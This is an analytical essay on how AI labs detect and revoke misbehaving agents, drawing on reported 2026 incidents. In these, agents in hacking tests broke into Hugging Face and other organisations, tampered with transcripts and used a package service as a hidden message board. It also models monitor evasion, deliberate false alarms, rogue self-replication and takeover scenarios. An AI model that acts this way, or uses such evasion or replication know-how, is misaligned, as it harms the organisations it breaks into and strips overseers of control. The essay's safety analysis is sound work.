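In one of the better live results, the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a test of agents' hacking skills. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. However, the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so detection may have taken up to three days.

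Hugging Face also detected the intrusion while it was happening, using a system in which a language model sorts through security data. It then ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, which would usually have taken days. A faster investigation shortens the completion stage, because defenders can replace stolen credentials only once they know which ones the intruder took. But the intruding agents had already spent a weekend inside the company's systems. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

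OpenAI says its present monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is the strongest claim for monitoring, but that monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI had long used software to check its models' written reasoning, mainly when staff used them for coding and much less in research tests. It has since extended these checks to training and evaluations.

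If OpenAI counts from when agents obtained the first server's credentials, the page would have gone out before 04:38 on 10 July, about five hours before an agent posted the 14 Hugging Face tokens for others to use. Stopping the tests when the page went out would have prevented the whole attack on Hugging Face.

The claim is believable because the agents were very open in their reasoning about what they were doing. Some tried to tamper with their transcripts, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use.

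A replay is still much weaker evidence than a live detection. OpenAI built its present system after studying this incident, and it acknowledges that hindsight has made its reviews better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The next incident may look different. A replay of known bad runs also doesn't show how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised that week. It can show when the monitor would have alerted someone, but not how that person would have responded.

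Anthropic has a similar result with the same weakness. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new blocking tools blocked every incident in a set it had already found. Anthropic seems to consider this insufficient, since it has restricted its internal tests' access to the live internet until it can establish that its monitoring is reliable.

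### What monitoring has missed

Those incidents come from Anthropic's review *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The review describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

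In one incident, a false tip that an AI model sent to the police went unnoticed for 72 days. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted the tip there. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

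The police had not noticed the false tip either. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they found it in the site's records only after Anthropic called. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. An ordinary spam filter prevented the harm, but it did not alert anyone that an AI agent had done something it should not have.

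Anthropic missed actual break-ins as well as the false tip, which was minor enough that a monitor designed to find break-ins might reasonably ignore it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Virtualization Review (2026) dates the earliest case to April. Anthropic stopped the tests on 23 July and found all three cases the next day, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days before, not because an alarm had gone off.

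The search was incomplete too. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models had also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts found signs of internet access in 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

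That result is good evidence that software can review records on a scale no human team could manage. The earlier failure came mostly from checking too few records. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. A company that checks a random 5% of its sessions has a 95% chance of not checking any given bad one, however good its monitor is.

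### When written reasoning stops being informative

Monitoring a model's reasoning works best when the model has never had an incentive to disguise it. Training can create that incentive by accident. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

Anyone who judged such a model by its reasoning would think it had improved more than it had. This is a problem for companies, because the obvious response to alarming reasoning is to train the model not to produce it. Anthropic tries to avoid training on reasoning because it is concerned that this teaches a model to hide what it is really thinking. It still found that errors in how it set up its training software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on reasoning.

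A capable model may be able to evade a monitor it knows about. Defenders therefore need signals that do not depend on the model's honesty, such as the identity provider's log of new accounts.

### A thousand alarms a day

A monitor that is almost never wrong can still overwhelm the people who answer it. Suppose a company's agents run ten million sessions a day, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 0.01% of harmless sessions:

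10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alarms a day

If a person needs 15 minutes to check each one, that is 250 hours of work a day, or more than 30 people on full shifts. Suppose also that one session a day is a real attempt at entrenchment, and the monitor always catches it. The chance that any given alarm is real is

1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

One real attempt a day is a high estimate. Anthropic's search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, although it would not have counted minor ones. If real attempts are rarer, an even smaller share of alarms would be real, and someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms will probably expect the next one to be false too.

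Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms. If a second check discards 99% of the false alarms and keeps the real one, people have 11 alarms to look at instead of 1,001, and the chance that each is real rises to about 9%. Hugging Face's system does this by connecting separate warning signs. But the two checks have to be reasonably independent. If both rely on the model's written reasoning, a model that leaves its plan out of that reasoning gets past both.

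Mandiant advises companies to treat even routine alerts as urgent, because criminals who break in often hand over their access to a second group, and the median time before they do so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The advice is sensible for a company with ten alerts a day, but people can't treat a thousand alerts a day as urgent, so software has to do most of the sorting at a company with that many.

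### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Once an alarm looks serious, the head of security has to decide whether to shut the agents down. Suppose a shutdown costs $1 million in lost business, and a real breach would cost $500 million. Shutting down pays if

*chance of a real breach* > *cost of shutdown* / *loss it prevents* = 1 / 500 = 0.2%

The company should therefore shut down even if it is 99% sure that the alarm is false. But only about 0.1% of the unsorted alarms in the previous example are real, which is below the threshold. Shutting down for each one would cost about $1 billion a day to prevent one $500 million breach. After the second check, each alarm has a 9% chance of being real, so a $1 million shutdown avoids an expected loss of about $45 million.

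The loss in this formula includes only the damage a shutdown can still prevent, so the threshold doubles to 0.4% if the intruder has already done half the damage. People who fear AI takeover would put the loss far higher. If it were $500 billion, the threshold would drop to 0.0002%, and every one of the thousand daily alarms would justify a shutdown. No company could operate like that, so a firm that accepted the larger figure would have to make its shutdowns much cheaper or its alarms much more accurate.

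Organisations often hesitate to shut a system down even when the expected harm of waiting is clearly greater. A shutdown is sure to cause disruption, and everyone knows who ordered it. If it prevents a breach, there may be no evidence that it did, and the person who ordered it can seem to have panicked. Nobody knows the true probability of a breach either, so people rely on experience, which consists mostly of false alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. Those warnings were not about intrusions, but the reviewers faced a similar problem.

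The information may also not reach the people who can act on it. OpenAI staff saw agents using the package service as a message board in May and again in June. But OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. The company is now writing down which behaviours require escalation and who has the authority to pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

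### Stopping first and checking afterwards

A company can avoid much of this hesitation by deciding in advance when to pause. OpenAI's new rule does this for its most severe alarms, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary. These alarms page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the old practice, someone had to make the case for stopping.

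The half-hour comes on top of the time taken to notify staff, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass before the pause. An hour would have been soon enough to stop the agents long before they reached Hugging Face's clusters. But it is too slow to stop an agent from creating a backup credential, which agents did within 13 minutes at OpenAI and about five at a ConnectWise customer. After a pause, staff would still have to search for whatever the agent had set up.

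The rule also depends on what people accept as proof that an alarm is false. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the network scan to a hacking test. If they had accepted that explanation as proof of a false alarm, the new rule would have let the test continue. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, but this would not have helped in June, because people did answer.

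Anthropic's new classifier acts without waiting for a person. It checks for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the decision takes almost no time, the agent may never get a foothold.

Automatic stops are sometimes wrong, as Hugging Face found while investigating an attack on its systems. It first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, whose safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and reports that they refused much of the work. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A firm unable to run its own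 model would have lost time while the intruder was possibly still inside.

Whether a company can tolerate false stops depends mostly on how much each one halts. Suppose a rule like OpenAI's applies to ten severe alarms a day, and staff clear nine in time, so the tenth causes a pause. If that alarm is always false and the pause costs $10,000 in delayed work, the rule costs about $3.7 million a year. It would pay for itself if it prevented one $500 million breach in a century. If each pause instead stopped all the company's agents and cost $1 million, the rule would cost $365 million a year.

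This favours pausing one session at a time and keeping its data, so that staff can restart it if the alarm was false. But pausing one agent does not stop the others working with it. In July, hundreds of agents shared what they found, so a useful rule would also need to extend the pause to more sessions when several related ones trigger alarms. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every test of a given type at once.

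A rival or criminal who knew what triggered the stops could also set them off on purpose to halt a company's business. An AI could keep causing false alarms until staff raised the threshold or stopped paying attention. Worse, if the same rule covers the defenders' own AI tools, an intruder might be able to shut those down during an attack.

Defenders can limit the damage from deliberate false alarms by having automatic stops affect only the agent whose own recorded actions caused the alarm, and by requiring a second person to approve any wider stop. They could also exempt their monitoring tools from automatic stops, but those tools would then need separate supervision, since an AI that took one over would also be exempt. These measures don't remove the problem entirely, but they make a deliberate false alarm less useful, because the agent that causes it usually stops only itself.

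### What live drills would have to show

Companies could replace much of the argument about monitoring with measurements. Mandiant already recommends timing how long security teams take to detect and respond to staged attacks, and OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test its controls. To test whether responders would catch an AI system entrenching itself, a company would have to use agents with ordinary permissions to stage the attacks at random times, including nights and weekends, without telling the responders. The attacks should involve behaviour that the monitor's builders have not seen. Some of the agents should leave their plans out of their written reasoning, so that the company learns how well its other signals work alone.

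For each drill, the company would record when the misuse began, when an alarm reached a person and when the agent stopped. It would also count how often legitimate work was stopped over the same period, since a monitor that halts everything would pass every drill. Staff might start assuming that real alarms are drills, so they would have to respond fully to every alarm and learn only afterwards whether it was a drill.

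If the company measured how long an alarm takes to reach someone separately from how long staff take to respond, it could see which delay to fix. Suppose that in 50 hypothetical drills, an alarm reaches someone in time in 45, and staff stop the agent before it has a backup credential in 27 of those. The defence works in 54% of the drills. A perfect monitor would raise that to only 60% if staff responded as they do now. Stopping the agent promptly after every timely alarm would raise it to 90% with the existing monitor.

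## Whether surviving revocation would give an AI lasting power

An AI survives revocation if it still has a working credential after the defenders have revoked everything they know about. The intruder in one ConnectWise customer's account kept such a credential for up to four days, until Huntress removed it. People who fear an AI takeover are worried about something much larger than temporary access to one account.

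### Three outcomes

The mildest outcome is a foothold that someone finds weeks later. The maintenance agent's second account might last until the next audit, and the agent could do a lot of damage before then, but its access would end when the security team deleted the account. In a worse outcome, a few copies of the AI stay hidden on machines the company doesn't control, and nobody can be sure of having found the last one. In the worst outcome, the AI has so much computing power, money or human help that people could not remove it even if they knew where it was.

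An AI with a foothold would still have to complete two steps to gain an irreversible advantage. It would first have to build a population of copies that can pay for or steal computers and replace the copies it loses. That population would then have to overtake opponents who start far ahead. As an illustration, if each step succeeded one time in ten, one foothold in a hundred would lead to an irreversible advantage. Treating surviving revocation as the end of human control assumes that both steps are close to certain to succeed.

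*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to that assumption. It argues that once an AI can replicate reliably, monitoring its requests and shutting down servers become ineffective, and people could permanently lose control. But the AI it describes also keeps improving as it spreads, which takes far more computing power than hiding.

### From one copy to a population

Several scenarios begin with an AI that copies itself onto computers around the world and coordinates the copies over the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites one such scenario, METR's rogue replication threat model (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, November 2024). *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the path to such a population of copies into four levels.

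An agent at the lowest level depends on a sponsor for its accounts and computers, and revoking its credentials stops it. An agent at the second level earns enough to cover its costs but still runs on one particular host, so shutting down that host stops it however much money it has. An agent at the third level starts copies elsewhere and keeps running if it loses any one machine. An agent at the highest level also rewrites its own tools and methods when companies change their defences.

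To pay its own way, an agent needs an expected income at least equal to its running costs:

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*

Here *R* is its revenue over some period, and *C* is the cost of computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. At the prices Palisade estimated, even a single accelerator for a small model would cost $60 to $96 a day. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. That is too little for one accelerator at those prices, but just enough for the cheapest system they mention, which costs about a dollar an hour to run. They also cite a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects.

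Those results are old by the standards of this field, and agents have improved a lot since. An AI could also make much more money from crime than from blogging. The thief who stole METR's key used nearly $30,000 of credits a day, although those credits could be spent only on one company's models.

Money is not enough if defenders remove copies faster than the AI can replace them. Qu and colleagues express this as a race between the rate at which copies start and the rate at which people take them down. If both rates stay constant, the expected population after *t* days is

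*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^((*s* − *d*)*t*)

where *N*₀ is the number of copies at the start, *s* is the number of new copies each one starts per day and *d* is the share of copies that defenders remove per day. Suppose each copy takes ten days on average to set up another, and defenders take twenty days on average to find each one. Then *s* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.05, the population doubles every two weeks, and ten copies become about 80,000 in six months. If defenders cut the average time to five days, the population instead halves every week.

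Luck matters most when there are few copies. When *s* is larger than *d*, the chance that the whole population dies out is

(*d*/*s*)^*N*₀

With the slower defenders, a single copy has a 50% chance of leaving no lasting population. For ten copies, the chance is about 0.1%. The figure for ten copies assumes that each copy survives or fails independently, as the formula for surviving footholds does. That assumption is just as doubtful here, because copies that pay with the same stolen money or rent from the same supplier are likely to be found together.

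A growing population would also run short of accelerators and become easier to notice, since every copy adds rentals, payments or thefts that somebody can trace. Staying small would make it harder to find but limit what it could do. So people may be able to keep a rogue population small even if they can't eliminate it. Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks treated autonomous replication as a capability requiring safeguards. But a population that nobody can shut down can still be weak, as many computer viruses are.

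The AI might also find hosts that vet their users less. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes Moltbunker, a project advertised as a way for agents to copy themselves across a decentralised network without gatekeepers. According to the essay, the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

### What has happened since 2024

METR published its threat model before models had copied themselves between machines in Palisade's tests or broken into Hugging Face. Both had happened by the summer of 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, therefore counts breaking into systems and breaking out of containment as things AI agents have already done. Sourbut still classes full escape and infiltration of an organisation from within as hypothetical, but thinks both may be close.

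*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario from May 2025, forecasts an earlier escape. In it, the first wave of rogue AIs appears in mid-2026, after a company releases a capable model whose weights anyone can download. By November 2026, about 100,000 instances are running, and 70% of them mainly try to earn money. Nobody has reported a rogue AI population close to that size.

Even in this scenario, the 100,000 instances do not take over. Governments could eliminate them all only by shutting down most data centres, which would be too expensive, so they target the most harmful instances. The rogue AIs lack the computing power to improve themselves much and stay well behind the leading companies' models. They become more dangerous in 2027, when someone steals a frontier model's weights and sells access to them. Most of the rogue AIs then switch to the stronger model. The scenario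 is fictional and doesn't prove what would happen, but it illustrates the difference between an AI population that people can't eliminate and one they can't defeat.

### A war game that the players lost

Players in a Washington war game, including prominent AI researchers and former government officials, judged a few escaped copies of an AI to be decisive. The game was based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of AI development written as a story.

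By one player's account, the AI in the game went rogue so conspicuously that everyone had a clear warning. The players shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and expand its power, and that they had therefore lost.

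The game is useful as a test of the players' plan. They shut down every AI that might have competed with the fugitive, and took months to do it. A real government could make the same mistakes, and it is better to discover them in a game. The game also suggests that a complete shutdown, like a credential rotation, can fail if it is too gradual.

The players' defeat is much weaker evidence about what an escaped AI could do. They agreed that the AI would likely return to power, but they did not play that out. Their opponent was also a superintelligence that could run on a few computers, whereas a few ordinary computers could not run a present-day frontier model at a useful speed. The game's premise becomes more realistic if future models need less hardware, but the players had no way to measure that.

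RAND has run a similar exercise, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn until the second turn, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's summary of the exercise, lists as one of its main lessons that governments need to establish who is behind an attack before they can shape an international response. The designers chose the week's delay, but OpenAI took at least as long to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

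### Why a fugitive copy would be weak

An escaped copy leaves behind most of what made the original powerful. It loses its developer's data centres, the legitimate access that let it work without breaking into systems, and the training that would have improved its next version. Its pursuers keep all three. Vermeer makes part of this argument, writing that a rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power among scattered devices while fighting their defences, whereas an AI built to hunt it could use whole data centres.

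In Anthropic's experiment with cheap television boxes, 15 boxes together produced 0.39 word fragments a second, or roughly one English word every three and a half seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. An AI would need about 1,500 boxes to match one hosted instance writing 30 words a second, even if the boxes shared the work perfectly. Models that could reliably direct the whole replication process were too large for such devices.

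Better devices would help, and Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's warning that a self-replicating AI could work out how to use unfamiliar devices and target data-centre processors. But catching up with a leading AI company would take far more than a few stolen processors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the escaped AI has 1,000 accelerators and doubles them every two months, while the strongest company pursuing it has a million and doubles them every year. The AI gains five doublings a year on the company, so it closes the thousandfold gap in about two years, when each has about four million accelerators. An operation that large could not stay hidden, and it would have to grow for two years without anyone cutting off its supply.

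A copy that cannot train also falls behind newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the length of tasks that AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, a copy that escaped today and never improved would face rivals in two years that could handle tasks about 11 times as long. It could switch to a newer model that anyone can download, as the rogue AIs do in the fictional timeline, but it would then be only as capable as the best model its pursuers had released or failed to protect.

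Still, the pursuers may not be able to use all their resources. They may not trust their own AI systems, especially if these are copies of the model that escaped. METR's researchers, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack using a model that had taken part in it. Governments may also disagree about what to do, and some may prefer to let rogue AIs work in their territory. An escaped AI could do great harm even if it were weaker than its pursuers, since a small group of criminals can already shut down a hospital. But doing harm wouldn't by itself give the AI power, and an open attack by a weak AI would give divided governments a reason to cooperate.

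### An AI that stays inside the company

The argument that an escaped AI would be weak does not apply to an AI that stays inside its developer's systems. If it secretly controlled part of those systems, it could keep using the data centres, the trusted access and the training runs. In a comment quoted in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the scenario Cotra had in mind, the AI would take over the AI company first.

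Such a takeover might begin with a small rogue deployment that gains control of the systems meant to detect it. The company, seeing nothing wrong, would go on buying computers and training better models, providing resources that an escaped AI would have to earn or steal. The hidden agents could interfere with that training so that newer models help conceal and expand the deployment.

Fiction writers have given their AIs similar advantages. *What if Agent 4 breaks out* compares four stories about escaped AIs, two of which end in humanity's defeat. In both, nobody detects the escape at first, the AI keeps improving, and it has advanced robots to act in the physical world. In one, most of the improvement happens at the company that built it. In the story where the escaped AIs are weak and everyone knows about them, they are one cause of upheaval among many. These stories show what their writers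 thought an AI would need to win, not how likely any of this is.

Staying inside the company also has a serious disadvantage, because the deployment must remain secret or depend on people deciding not to shut it down. A population of escaped AIs might survive even after everyone learned of it. The more important question for takeover is whether agents can now hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, because success would give them resources that no escaped AI could easily match. METR judged in early 2026 that agents could not hide such a deployment.

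### What is left when ordinary revocation has failed

If a dangerous AI did spread worldwide, governments would have few good ways to remove it. Vermeer examined three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumed an extreme case, in which the AI threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government and can function without people to maintain its machines. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would probably be better if anyone knew where the AI was.

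The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many of the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding can weaken the pulse tenfold. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, so people might lose the power and communications they needed to fight what remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

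Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still extremely harmful, because banks, emergency services and industrial systems depend on it. One approach is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail about a day after the system was disabled, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The United States could also try to stop traffic from being routed, but it would need to control most of the largest network operators, many of which are abroad.

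Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Any of these shutdowns would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet.

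The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes programs that would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and others that would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the alternatives, but they remain highly speculative. A program sent to delete the copies might fail if it had too little freedom to act, but one with enough freedom to succeed might itself escape human control. Releasing self-spreading programs could also damage the computers that people were trying to save.

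Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on preventing that spread and plan a joint response in advance. This supports an important part of the worry about entrenchment, which is that the last resorts are poor. But Vermeer assumes the AI has already spread worldwide, so the study does not show that an AI that survives revocation would get that far.

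### When a few hours could matter

Once a population of AI copies is growing, a few extra hours make little difference. If the population doubles every two weeks, a five-hour head start makes it only about 1% larger at any later date. Hours matter much more at the beginning, when they may determine whether there are ten copies, one, or none. They also matter if the AI can use them to do something irreversible.

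| What would give the AI a lasting advantage | Whether its starting permissions matter |
|---|---|
| Copying a frontier model's weights to outside machines | Very much: it needs a way to reach the weights and a fast connection out |
| Taking over its developer's monitoring or signing keys | Very much, although agents can sometimes gain wider permissions |
| Altering the training of later models | Very much: few agents outside an AI company could reach it |
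| Causing physical damage or spending money that nobody can recover | Very much: it needs control of machinery or funds |
| Paying for computers and getting past identity checks after escaping | Little: this depends on its abilities and on outside companies |
| Staying ahead of its pursuers | Little: this depends on their AI systems and how well governments cooperate |

The maintenance agent starts with none of the first three kinds of access. In a few hours it could create a second account, or perhaps run a small open model on a rented machine, but it would still be far from an irreversible advantage. It could still cause lasting damage if the company had also given it control of payments or industrial equipment.

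If a research agent at a leading AI company can change training code or the monitoring system, an hour may be enough for it to make a hidden change that affects models for months, even if it never copies itself outside the company. Revoking its credentials would not remove the change. The company would have to find it, check every model trained since, and possibly retrain some of them.

The same revocation latency can therefore be acceptable for one agent and far too long for another. A company that cannot respond within minutes can still withhold the permissions an agent could use to do harm that quickly, or require two people to approve each use of them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for access to their model weights.
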